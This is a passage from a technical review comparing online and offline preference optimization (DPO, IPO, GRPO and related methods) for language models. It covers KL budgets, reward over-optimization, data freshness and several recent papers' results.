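Tang and colleagues compare policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, which they treat as a budget that training uses up. They chose not to control for compute, another possible budget, although online training needs more of it. KL divergence has the advantage of putting runs with different learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths on one scale, as in the reward-KL curves for DPO.

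However, KL divergence measures how much the distribution of responses has changed, not whether the change matters. Suppose the SFT model opens half its answers with "Sure", and training makes it do so every time without changing anything else. The KL divergence from the SFT model is then $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the answers are no better. If the SFT model insults the user in 1% of its answers and training removes only those, the change is far more valuable, but the divergence is 0.01 nats.

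Response length also matters because the divergence adds up over tokens. A shift of 0.05 nats per token comes to 2.5 nats for a 50-token summary and 5 nats for a 100-token one, so a method that lengthens responses uses more of its divergence budget for the same change per token.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N for a similar improvement. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much optimization different algorithms have done. This objection is weaker here because online and offline training minimize the same loss, though they may still move different distances for a similar improvement. Comparing peak win rates avoids the problem, because a curve's maximum height doesn't depend on how one measures the horizontal axis.

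### Gold reward, proxy reward and over-optimization

In these experiments, the gold win rate first rises with KL divergence and then falls, both online and offline. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern, called over-optimization, for PPO and best-of-N in 2022. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and labeled 100,000 pairs with it. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and later fell. By the time it fell, the policy was raising the proxy's score with responses that the proxy overrated.

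With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that depend on the proxy. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 at a distance of 20 nats and drops to 0.79 by 100 nats. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold rewards. A stronger KL penalty made a run stop earlier on the curve without raising the curve itself, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

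Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that offline methods also over-optimize, even though they have no separate proxy model to over-optimize against. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a third pairwise loss, SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$ each. They used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward.

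Win rates rose and then fell in the same way as KL divergence increased, and the 2022 formula fitted them well. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The 1B model deteriorated almost at once, while IPO on the 6.9B model showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss that leaves much of the policy undetermined. The three-response example that Xu and colleagues used against DPO shows the same weakness.

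Some runs with weak regularization performed best after only 25% of the first pass through the data. An offline baseline scored at the end of training may therefore be well past its peak, and comparing it with the best checkpoint of an online run would then exaggerate the gap.

### The size of the gap on four tasks

Tang and colleagues plotted checkpoints from throughout training, which largely avoids this error. Online training generally had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every task. The difference was larger on Reddit summarization and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues than on Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The paper plots these results as curves without tabulating the peaks, and describes the overall gap as statistically significant.

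The set-up may give online training an advantage, because the proxy may learn the gold model's judgments more easily than it would learn human preferences. Those judgments are probably more consistent than people's, and both models belong to the T5 family. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the controlled setting may affect how hard reward modeling is. They also took their evaluation prompts from the training data and did not use state-of-the-art models.

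They then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

### The same data in a different order

Online training might outperform offline training only because it generates many more responses than a stored dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had generated, with the proxy's labels, and trained offline on the saved data. Training on the pairs in their original order would repeat the online run, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware, so they shuffled the data first. Shuffling doesn't change which responses the data covers.

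The shuffled data hardly improved offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. Coverage alone therefore can't explain the gap on the other tasks. A little shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling lowered performance. The responses apparently need to come from a recent version of the model, though not necessarily the latest.

The second explanation was that the stored responses weren't good enough. To test this, Tang and colleagues replaced both responses in each pair with samples from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled the new pairs with the gold model. Offline training on these much better responses improved only slightly on the SFT model.

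This result makes more sense given that the offline loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, and doesn't directly train the model to imitate good responses. If the SFT model would hardly ever write either response in a pair, training on the pair teaches it which one is better, but not necessarily to write like either. The theory behind IPO predicts an improvement over the policy that wrote the data, but it assumes that this policy could have written any response.

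Two more datasets helped to separate the quality of the responses from their closeness to the SFT model:

| Who wrote the two responses | Closeness to the SFT model | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both close, since SFT used both responses | Hard to beat |
| SFT model and online policy after 800 steps | One response close | About as good as the original data, depending on the task |
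| Online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Neither close | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Neither close | Slightly better than SFT |

The paired responses from 800 and 4,000 steps differ clearly in quality, but this didn't help, because at least one response had to be something the SFT model might plausibly write. An offline method can look weak because its training pairs came from a much stronger model, even if there is nothing wrong with its loss. Two offline results on the same prompts are comparable only if the responses also came from the same source.

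### Better at ranking, worse at writing

A policy can be used to classify which of two responses is preferred, by picking the one whose probability has risen more relative to the SFT model. Tang and colleagues asked whether offline policies do worse because they classify preferences less accurately than the proxy preference model.

The offline policies ranked the training pairs less accurately than the proxy models did, at 60 to 70% compared with 70 to 90%. The online policies were at or below 50%, yet they wrote the best responses. Among offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

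For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses with gold rewards of 1, 0 and 3, and the only stored pair compares the first two. The SFT model generates the three responses with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

| Policy | Probability of response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Ranks the stored pair correctly | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes | 1.10 |
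| B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | No | 2.74 |

Policy B has nearly stopped generating the two stored responses, so it hardly matters which one it ranks higher. Online training pushes a model toward this state because each batch contains responses the current model is likely to generate, and nothing in the training keeps the model accurate on old ones. Accuracy on stored pairs is therefore a poor substitute for sampling from the model, though this doesn't mean that accurate ranking makes a policy write badly.

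Rafailov and colleagues reached the same conclusion with larger models and real preference labels. Ranking accuracy had little or no relationship to GPT-4 win rate for DPO and SLiC. It had a weak positive relationship for IPO, but this disappeared when they compared models of the same size. Training loss was no better at predicting win rate. These results are another reason to doubt choosing settings by held-out reward accuracy, as in the MMPO experiments.

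In both studies, the winning responses in the dataset also became less probable during training. Tang and colleagues saw the largest drop in offline runs. But Rafailov and colleagues found that win rate improved at first as this probability fell, and that win rate declined only later. Some loss of probability is therefore normal during training.

### Imitation losses and larger models

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap between online and offline training comes from contrasting two responses rather than from using stored ones. They used a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair, and the gap remained on two of the three datasets tested. On the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training did about as well as online training, or slightly better at large KL divergences.

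But with this imitation loss, training on the shuffled online data gave about the same results as online training. Coverage was enough here, although the order of the data had mattered for IPO. Part of the problem with training on old responses therefore seems to come from contrastive losses such as IPO and DPO, so the paper's finding about order shouldn't be extended to every offline method.

Larger policies reduced the gap, but slowly. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters while keeping the same proxy. On summarization and helpfulness, training on shuffled online data came much closer to online training as the policy grew. Training on the original stored pairs caught up more slowly, and Tang and colleagues could not tell whether it would close the gap completely. The larger policies were also trained with smaller batches and fewer steps, so these results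 don't isolate the effect of size.

### A puzzle about information

The online learner gets its labels from a reward model trained on the stored human labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out how odd it is that this helps. The reward model can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any to what the human labels contain, and sampling from the policy adds none either.

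They also prove that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. Leave out the reference policy for simplicity, and suppose that every reward model has the form $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for some policy $\pi$. Fitting the stored pairs then gives a best reward model $\log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$, which rewards varied responses, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

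The maximum is at $\pi = \hat\pi$, which is the policy that offline training finds when it fits the same pairs directly, so the reward model was unnecessary. A similar proof covers DPO with a reference policy, provided that the network can represent the best solution. Neither proof requires the pairs to cover the possible responses, because training has the same set of optima with or without the reward model, whatever the data.

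In practice the detour helps. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference compares offline DPO with online DPO on Reddit summaries, using the same loss, settings and human labels. For the online version, the starting policy writes 25 summaries per post, and a reward model picks the best and the worst as a new pair. GPT-4o then compares the trained model's summaries with human-written ones. The win rates are averages over three seeds, in percent:

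| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO is about 6 points ahead after the same number of training steps. With 600 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so this lead is fairly convincing, but the difference between the last two rows on the 2.8B model is not convincing.

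### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that online and offline training differ in how much data they need. Checking a completed sudoku requires only a few rules, while solving one takes search. Similarly, a simple reward function may describe what makes a summary good, even if the policy that writes good summaries is complicated. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can learn the simple rule first, and reinforcement learning then derives the policy from it. Offline training has to learn the complicated policy directly from the preference labels, and may produce one that fits the labeled pairs but doesn't follow from any simple rule.

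This difference persists regardless of network size. A reward model scores a finished text, while a policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists. The policy's probabilities for that word must therefore reflect how good the possible continuations are. DPO computes its implicit reward from these word-by-word probabilities, so that reward is as hard to learn as the policy.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives two pieces of evidence that judging is easier here. On held-out human comparisons, the 1.4B reward model reached a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward; guessing would give 0.5. Part of this gap reflects the scale of the rewards, since DPO's small $\beta$ of 0.05 pulls its predictions toward 0.5 even when the ranking is right. But the reward model was also better at choosing among several samples, a test that reward scale doesn't affect.

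Comparing reward models of different sizes provides a second kind of evidence. When a 6.9B policy generated up to 25 summaries, a 1.4B reward model chose among them almost as well as a 6.9B one. For a 1.4B policy, a larger reward model did not clearly help. These results fit the idea of a simple reward function, but noisy labels or too few samples could also hide the advantage of a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues did find that larger reward models helped, but the range they tested started with much smaller models.

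### Where the online advantage should disappear

If the explanation is right, using a reward model should bring no advantage when judging is as hard as writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this prediction in two ways with the 1.4B model.

One test shortens the task to two-word summaries, which leaves little planning for a policy to learn beyond what a judge has to know. The other test makes judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words they share, in the same order, with a reference summary that neither model sees. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary, and writing the best summary would then be trivial.

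| Task | Offline DPO | Offline DPO, then online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, human labels (win rate) | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary summaries, pairs from the SFT model with GPT-4o labels (win rate) | 56.8 | 65.2 |
| Two-word summaries (win rate) | 21.9 | 23.2 |
| ROUGE-L score | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The advantage nearly vanishes in both tests, as predicted, but other explanations predict much the same result. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the stored pairs cover a larger share of them and an offline policy has less room to drift. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model has to infer a hidden text, and a poor reward model would not help online training under any theory.

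The experiment in the table's second row is meant to rule out that reward models perform better because they make better use of varied data. Its pairs came only from the SFT model, and a round of online DPO after offline DPO still added 8.4 points. However, online DPO started directly from the SFT model scored 58.8, only 2 points above offline DPO. That lead was 6.4 points when the offline summaries came from many policies. Much of the first round's advantage thus disappeared when the offline data came from the SFT model itself, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding about closeness to that model.

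Neither paper's explanation is complete. Tang and colleagues' shuffled runs used the proxy's labels, so they already had the benefit of a separately trained judge, but on most tasks they still fell short of online training. Ease of judging therefore can't be the whole reason online training does better. Continuous sampling can't be either, since the online runs in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* sampled all their responses once, before training began, and still beat offline DPO. The proof that fresh samples add no information covers only what a perfect optimizer could learn from the labels, so fresh samples might still help an imperfect one.

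### The case for improving offline methods

Tang and colleagues don't think offline methods are bound to do worse. They recommend more care about where the data come from, since pairs close to the starting model helped and a dataset that developers update repeatedly is effectively online. Rafailov and colleagues' results suggest two easier measures: saving several checkpoints during the first pass through the data, and considering a loss such as IPO that is less prone to over-optimization.

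Others try to correct the loss. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that offline training goes wrong because its regularization fades. Near the start of training, the DPO and IPO losses contain a squared term that acts like a KL penalty as long as the responses come from the current model. Once the policy has moved away from the starting model, the same term, computed on stored responses, can raise the probability of texts outside the data, which have no labels.

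Their remedy is to multiply the loss on each pair by an importance weight,

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

A pair's weight increases with how likely the current model is to write its responses, relative to the reference policy. In the earlier example of two models with the same DPO loss, the log-ratios were +2 and −3 in one and −5 and −10 in the other. The first pair gets a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the second gets $e^{-15}$, or about 0.0000003. Ordinary DPO would weight both pairs equally. With these weights, the second pair has practically no further effect, and training stops lowering the probabilities of its two responses.

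The weights need almost no extra computation, because DPO already calculates these probabilities. But the weights can become extreme. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% less probable, the whole response becomes about 170 times less probable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which makes training more stable but the correction inexact. They report less over-optimization than with ordinary DPO and IPO, especially when regularization is weak, and better performance than other offline remedies.

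Even without the cap, the correction is exact only if the reference policy wrote the stored responses and could also write everything the current model writes. Many preference datasets fail the first condition because their responses come from other models. Reweighting also can't add missing responses, so if the current model starts writing answers unlike any in the stored pairs, the weights can't show whether those answers are good.

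## DPO with responses refreshed during training

The DPO loss doesn't require old responses, so a developer can also apply it to responses the current model writes during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo, Zhang and colleagues proposed a fully online version in which another language model labels the new responses. Other groups had already used iterative DPO, which collects new pairs in a few large rounds.

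This version of DPO is a useful baseline because it differs from offline DPO only in its data. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta used it to test how often the responses need refreshing, and compared the results with GRPO's.

### The synchronization interval

Their set-up keeps two copies of the model. One is in training, and the other (the generator) writes the responses. Training proceeds as follows:

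1. Copy the starting model's weights into the generator.
2. Take a batch of prompts and let the generator write several responses to each.
3. Score the responses with a reward model or, for mathematics, with a program that checks the answer.
4. Form one preference pair per prompt from the scored responses.
5. Update the model in training once with the DPO loss.
6. After every $s$ updates, copy the trained model's weights into the generator. Then return to step 2.

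The interval $s$ determines how old the responses are. Training is fully online when $s = 1$, because the latest model always writes the responses, and offline when $s = \infty$, because the generator never changes. Intermediate values make it semi-online. Over 1,000 updates, an interval of 100 gives ten versions of the generator, and the average response comes from a model about 50 updates old. Iterative DPO usually has an even longer interval, often a full pass through the data.

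A longer interval lets the generator write more responses in parallel, because it stays the same for $s$ updates and can write the responses for all of them together.

The offline runs are a fairly strong baseline. Their responses come from the starting model, and Tang and colleagues had found that offline training works best on responses close to that model. The same reward model or program also labels the pairs in every run, so the online runs don't have the advantage of a better labeler.

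### Results with and without checkable answers

All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues used problems from the public NuminaMath collection and paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. They skipped a problem at any training step where its responses were all correct or all incorrect. For open-ended instructions, they took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and paired the response that a public reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest.

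The mathematics scores below are percentages of correct answers. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates, and "GPT-4" stands for an older version from November 2023. (Two columns of the paper's results appear to have each other's headings, judging by their error bars and by another table. They are in the corrected order here.)

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
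|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
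| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Every run with refreshed responses beat offline DPO on every measure. In mathematics, refreshing the responses once every 100 updates was enough to match online DPO. The only sign that a longer interval hurts performance is the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge, where $s = 10$ was 7 points behind online DPO.

The differences between online DPO and GRPO are harder to interpret. Online DPO leads by 5 points on Arena-Hard with one judge and trails by 4 with the other. In mathematics, the error margins (just over 1 point on Math500) come from sampling 50 answers per problem and exclude variation between training runs, so a half-point lead is very weak evidence that either method is better.

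### Separating the loss from the data

Fresh responses account for GRPO's whole advantage over offline DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Math500. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as judge, GRPO scored 19.7 points higher than offline DPO. Online DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but refreshes the responses, scored 23.4 points higher than offline DPO, and replacing its loss with GRPO lowered the score by 3.7. On Math500, refreshing the responses added 5.0 points and replacing the loss took away 0.6. Without the online DPO run, a paper might attribute GRPO's lead to reinforcement learning, and a comparison of offline DPO with PPO could mislead in the same way.

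Other experiments in mathematics also suggest that the loss matters little once responses are refreshed during training. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, instead of using a single pair, and combining the DPO loss with GRPO's. Neither change made a substantial difference, and neither did adding an SFT term, which other researchers use to stop the chosen response from becoming less probable. In these runs, its probability hardly fell even without the term.

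In mathematics, however, the comparison between offline and online DPO is not fully controlled, because the semi-online and online runs also updated the reference model during training, while the offline run kept it fixed. The instruction runs are better evidence because all of them kept it fixed, and the gap between offline and online DPO is larger there.

In those runs, 1,500 updates with 32 prompts per batch amount to 48 passes through the 1,000 prompts. The paper doesn't make clear whether the offline generator produced new responses on each pass. If it produced them only once, the offline model trained on the same pairs repeatedly, and some of the gap comes from that repetition rather than from the age of the responses. Saving the checkpoint with the best held-out reward limits the effect of repetition but doesn't give the offline run more data.

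On the instruction task, offline and online DPO used the same learning rate and the same $\beta$ of 0.01. That $\beta$ is about three times the best value that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for offline DPO on a similar model. Tuning the offline run separately might have narrowed the gap, though probably not by 23 points.

### Instability

Refreshing the responses creates problems that offline DPO doesn't have. In mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference model could collapse into very short answers, and its validation reward fell as the answers got shorter. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more likely to be correct, so the preferred response in a pair was often the shorter one, and the model learned to shorten its answers instead of getting them right. Updating the reference model prevented the collapse.

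On open-ended instructions, the responses grew longer instead, because the reward model gives longer responses higher scores. To counter this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward. They left out $s = 100$ on this task because training was too unstable.

DPO runs also diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues suspected the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients plus a small constant, $\epsilon$. When the gradients are close to zero, a very small $\epsilon$ leaves the updates about as large as usual, so noise moves the model as far as a real signal would. They found that a larger $\epsilon$ made these failures rarer, and set it to $10^{-4}$ for mathematics and $10^{-8}$ for instructions.

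The model's next-token choices also became much less varied in the online and semi-online mathematics runs. Adding a bonus for variety to the loss did not reliably fix this.

A model's win rate can also rise while its other abilities get worse. The online DPO model that gained 31 points on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500. Training on both kinds of prompts together avoided this trade-off, giving 57.3% on Math500 and a win rate of 65.6%.

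### Fresh responses or a separate judge?

Iterative DPO usually trains a preference model on the stored pairs and uses it to label the new responses. It therefore differs from offline DPO in using both new responses and a preference model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the preference model is an important source of iterative DPO's advantage. Their offline method, DP3O, uses such a model without generating new responses.

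DP3O changes the labels in the DPO loss. An ordinary label says only that one response won. The preference model instead gives a probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response is better, and DP3O minimizes

$$-\big[q\log p_\theta + (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta)\big], \qquad q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the DPO-trained model itself implies, $\sigma$ of $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios. At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO.

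Suppose $\hat p$ is 0.6, so the two responses are nearly equal in quality. Widening the difference between the log-ratios always lowers the DPO loss. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.05$, DP3O widens the difference only to 8.1, where $p_\theta$ reaches 0.6, and reduces it if it grows further.

In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold standard to label Anthropic's dialogue data and judge the results. Every policy and preference model started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia SFT model. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds. Each round used a third of the prompts, with eight responses per prompt labeled by a preference model trained on the stored pairs.

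The scores below average two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Source of the labels | Stored responses | Fresh responses, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.26 (DPO) | 66.76 |
| Separate preference model, winner and loser only | – | 72.69 (iterative DPO) |
| Separate preference model, probabilities | 67.95 (DP3O) | 74.25 |

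In the upper right cell, the policy's own log-ratios decided which new response was better.

DP3O improved on DPO by 4.7 points, about half of iterative DPO's 9.4-point improvement. Zhang and colleagues call the performance of DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, but iterative DPO scored 4.7 points higher. Against the chosen responses alone, DP3O won 53% of comparisons and iterative DPO won 61%. DP3O trained faster than iterative DPO, taking 1.55 hours compared with 2.67, while DPO took 0.92.

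The table also shows roughly how much each ingredient contributes. Fresh responses added 3.5 points without a separate preference model and 6.3 points with one that supplied probabilities. The preference model added 4.7 points on stored responses and 7.5 on fresh ones. Each added more when combined with the other, so neither explains the gap alone. The results from Meta are consistent with this, since offline DPO still finished far behind even though a separate reward model labeled the offline pairs too.

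A separate preference model may help partly because DPO can memorize noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized the training labels, DPO learned them almost perfectly in three passes, while the separate model did no better than guessing. They attribute the difference to the size of the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in a 1.4-billion-parameter preference model and 103 million in the matching language model. Output layer size can't be the whole explanation, since training could also change the rest of the network in both models.

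The outcome also depends on how long the iterative baseline runs and how reliable the labels are. After two of its three rounds, iterative DPO scored 61.84, still slightly behind offline DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, it scored 54, above DPO's 49 but below DP3O's 60. With 45% flipped, its average win rate dropped to 11%, compared with 38% for DPO. At that noise level the preference model was very inaccurate, and each round trained the policy on the preference model's mistakes.

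DP3O's results on larger models are less convincing. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, 17.6 on Mistral 7B and 19.3 on Llama 3 8B, are 2.5 and 1.1 points higher than DPO's. But Zhang and colleagues took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper, where DPO was probably undertuned. They also left out methods that adjust for response length, including SimPO, whose scores in that paper are higher than DP3O's on both models.

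### Old responses with a moving reference

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) report in *Humanline* that offline training can match online training after two changes to the loss. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO, GRPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. They ran each method offline, on responses written by other models, and online, on responses written by the model in training. Both versions used the same prompts, number of examples and reward model, so that only the source of the responses would differ.

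The online versions had AlpacaEval 2 win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those of the offline versions. These runs included offline GRPO, which the Meta experiments did not, and it also fell well short of online GRPO. The disadvantage of stored responses is therefore not specific to DPO's loss.

The first change is to replace the reference model's weights every $k$ steps during training with the weights the policy had just before its latest update. The second is to limit how much a single token can contribute. Training stops adjusting a token's probability once it is more than 4.48 times, or less than 0.22 times, its probability under the reference model (±1.5 on a log scale). With both changes, the offline versions did about as well as the online ones on instruction following. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but the limits were necessary to close the gap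 completely.

Offline DPO with a moving reference model would have been a closer baseline here. Liu and colleagues describe online training as also updating its reference model, while the offline versions keep theirs fixed. Some of the original gap may therefore come from the fixed reference rather than from old responses. The fixed reference can't be the only cause in general, because the instruction runs at Meta kept the reference fixed throughout and online DPO still won easily.

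As in the PPO runs by Xu and colleagues, updating the reference model during training also lets the trained model move further from its starting point. The main results compare win rates without holding KL divergence equal, so the modified offline versions may have matched online training partly by moving further.

Liu and colleagues explain their method by people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They assume that people perceive the probabilities of texts the same way they perceive the probabilities of gambles, but acknowledge that this may not be true. The practical result doesn't depend on this explanation.

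The changes worked much less well on the quarter of the stored responses that were least probable under the starting model. A developer can check for this before training by measuring how probable the stored responses are under that model.

On math problems, the method let the model generate new responses less often. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when it refreshed its responses every 64 steps instead of every step. The modified version matched the accuracy of fully online GRPO, 59.3% on Math500 with a margin of 1.9 points. Updating the reference model at every step made training collapse here, but updating it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

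### Refreshing only some of the responses

Training can also combine stored and fresh pairs. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaAPO, a method for choosing which prompts are worth generating new responses for.

A small neural network uses how well the current model ranks a stored pair to assign the pair a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With probability $1 - w$, the model generates eight new responses to the prompt, and a reward model selects the best and worst as a new pair. The loss is then $w$ times the DPO loss on the stored pair plus $1 - w$ times the DPO loss on the new pair. Every eight steps, the network is trained to lower $w$ where the model ranks the new pair more confidently than the stored one, and to raise it in the opposite case.

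Yang and colleagues trained two SFT models on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are again length-controlled.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5 7B | Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.3 | 18.5 | 34.1 | 48.5 |
| Offline DPO | 25.2 | 28.9 | 36.8 | 49.0 |
| Offline SimPO | 38.2 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 54.6 |
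| Online DPO | 40.0 | 38.0 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| PPO | 40.5 | 40.8 | 44.3 | 55.1 |
| MetaAPO | 43.2 | 43.9 | 47.7 | 58.4 |

MetaAPO outperforms online DPO by 1 to 6 points while generating new responses for only 58% of the prompts. It isn't an offline method, so it doesn't close the gap between offline and online training, but it suggests that fully online training generates more responses than necessary.

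MetaAPO and online DPO trained on different data, though. According to the paper's pseudocode, MetaAPO trains only on prompts with new responses, using both the new pair and the stored pair for each. For every 100 prompts, it therefore learns from about 58 new pairs and 58 stored ones, while online DPO learns from 100 new ones. The stored pairs also have GPT-4 labels.

Extra data alone doesn't explain the result, since MetaAPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama dropped to 37.7, below online DPO, when both kinds of pairs had equal weight. Choosing the prompts seems to matter less for quality. With new responses for every prompt, the score was 42.0, only 1.2 points lower than with new responses for 58% of prompts. The evidence that selecting prompts reduces the number of new responses needed is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a better model.

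The table also shows that online DPO's lead depends on the choice of offline baseline. On Llama, online DPO leads offline DPO by 14.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but leads SimPO by only 1.8. Gorbatovski and colleagues found tuned DPO and SimPO less than a point apart on the same base model, so the 13-point gap between them here suggests that offline DPO's settings were poor. On Qwen, SimPO trails online DPO by 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 but scores slightly higher on Arena-Hard.

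### A research agent trained offline

Fresh responses are especially expensive for agents that search the web, because each one may require many searches and page visits. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, argue that such agents don't need online reinforcement learning. They first trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on 33,000 complete research sessions recorded from proprietary models. They then had the SFT model attempt further tasks several times each, used a language model to grade the attempts, and ran DPO on about 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts.

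The DPO stage improved on SFT in all six tests. The closest online competitor is WebExplorer-8B, which another group trained with reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark (% correct) | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer-8B, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
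| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer each win three tests, and their averages are almost equal, at 35.9 and 36.2. But the two models are matched only in approximate size. The two groups used different tasks and recorded sessions. WebExplorer had 13,000 SFT examples, and OffSeeker's larger set might make up for a weaker final stage of training. Zhou and colleagues also don't compare how much computation went into each model.

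The OffSeeker paper compares the cost of web searches during training, listing zero for OffSeeker and more than $2,918 for WebExplorer. The zero excludes the searches needed to record OffSeeker's training sessions. The paper's estimates for other systems assume 15 searches per task at $1 per thousand searches. At that rate, the searches for OffSeeker's 33,000 SFT sessions would have cost about $500, not counting discarded sessions and the attempts used for DPO. Offline training still looks cheaper, and other developers can reuse the published sessions.

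Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter SFT model of their own, but only for 50 steps and to measure its cost. The searches cost about $350. A longer, tuned run from OffSeeker's SFT model would be the right baseline for their claim.

The results table also includes two other systems before and after online reinforcement learning, which is closer to a controlled test. The training lowered DeepDive-9B's score on BrowseComp-ZH slightly, from 15.7 to 15.1. It raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2's score from 28.3 to 44.1 on the same benchmark and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA. Online training might have done little for OffSeeker, as with DeepDive-9B, or it might have produced a gain like WebSailor-v2's.

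## What online RLHF costs in labels and compute

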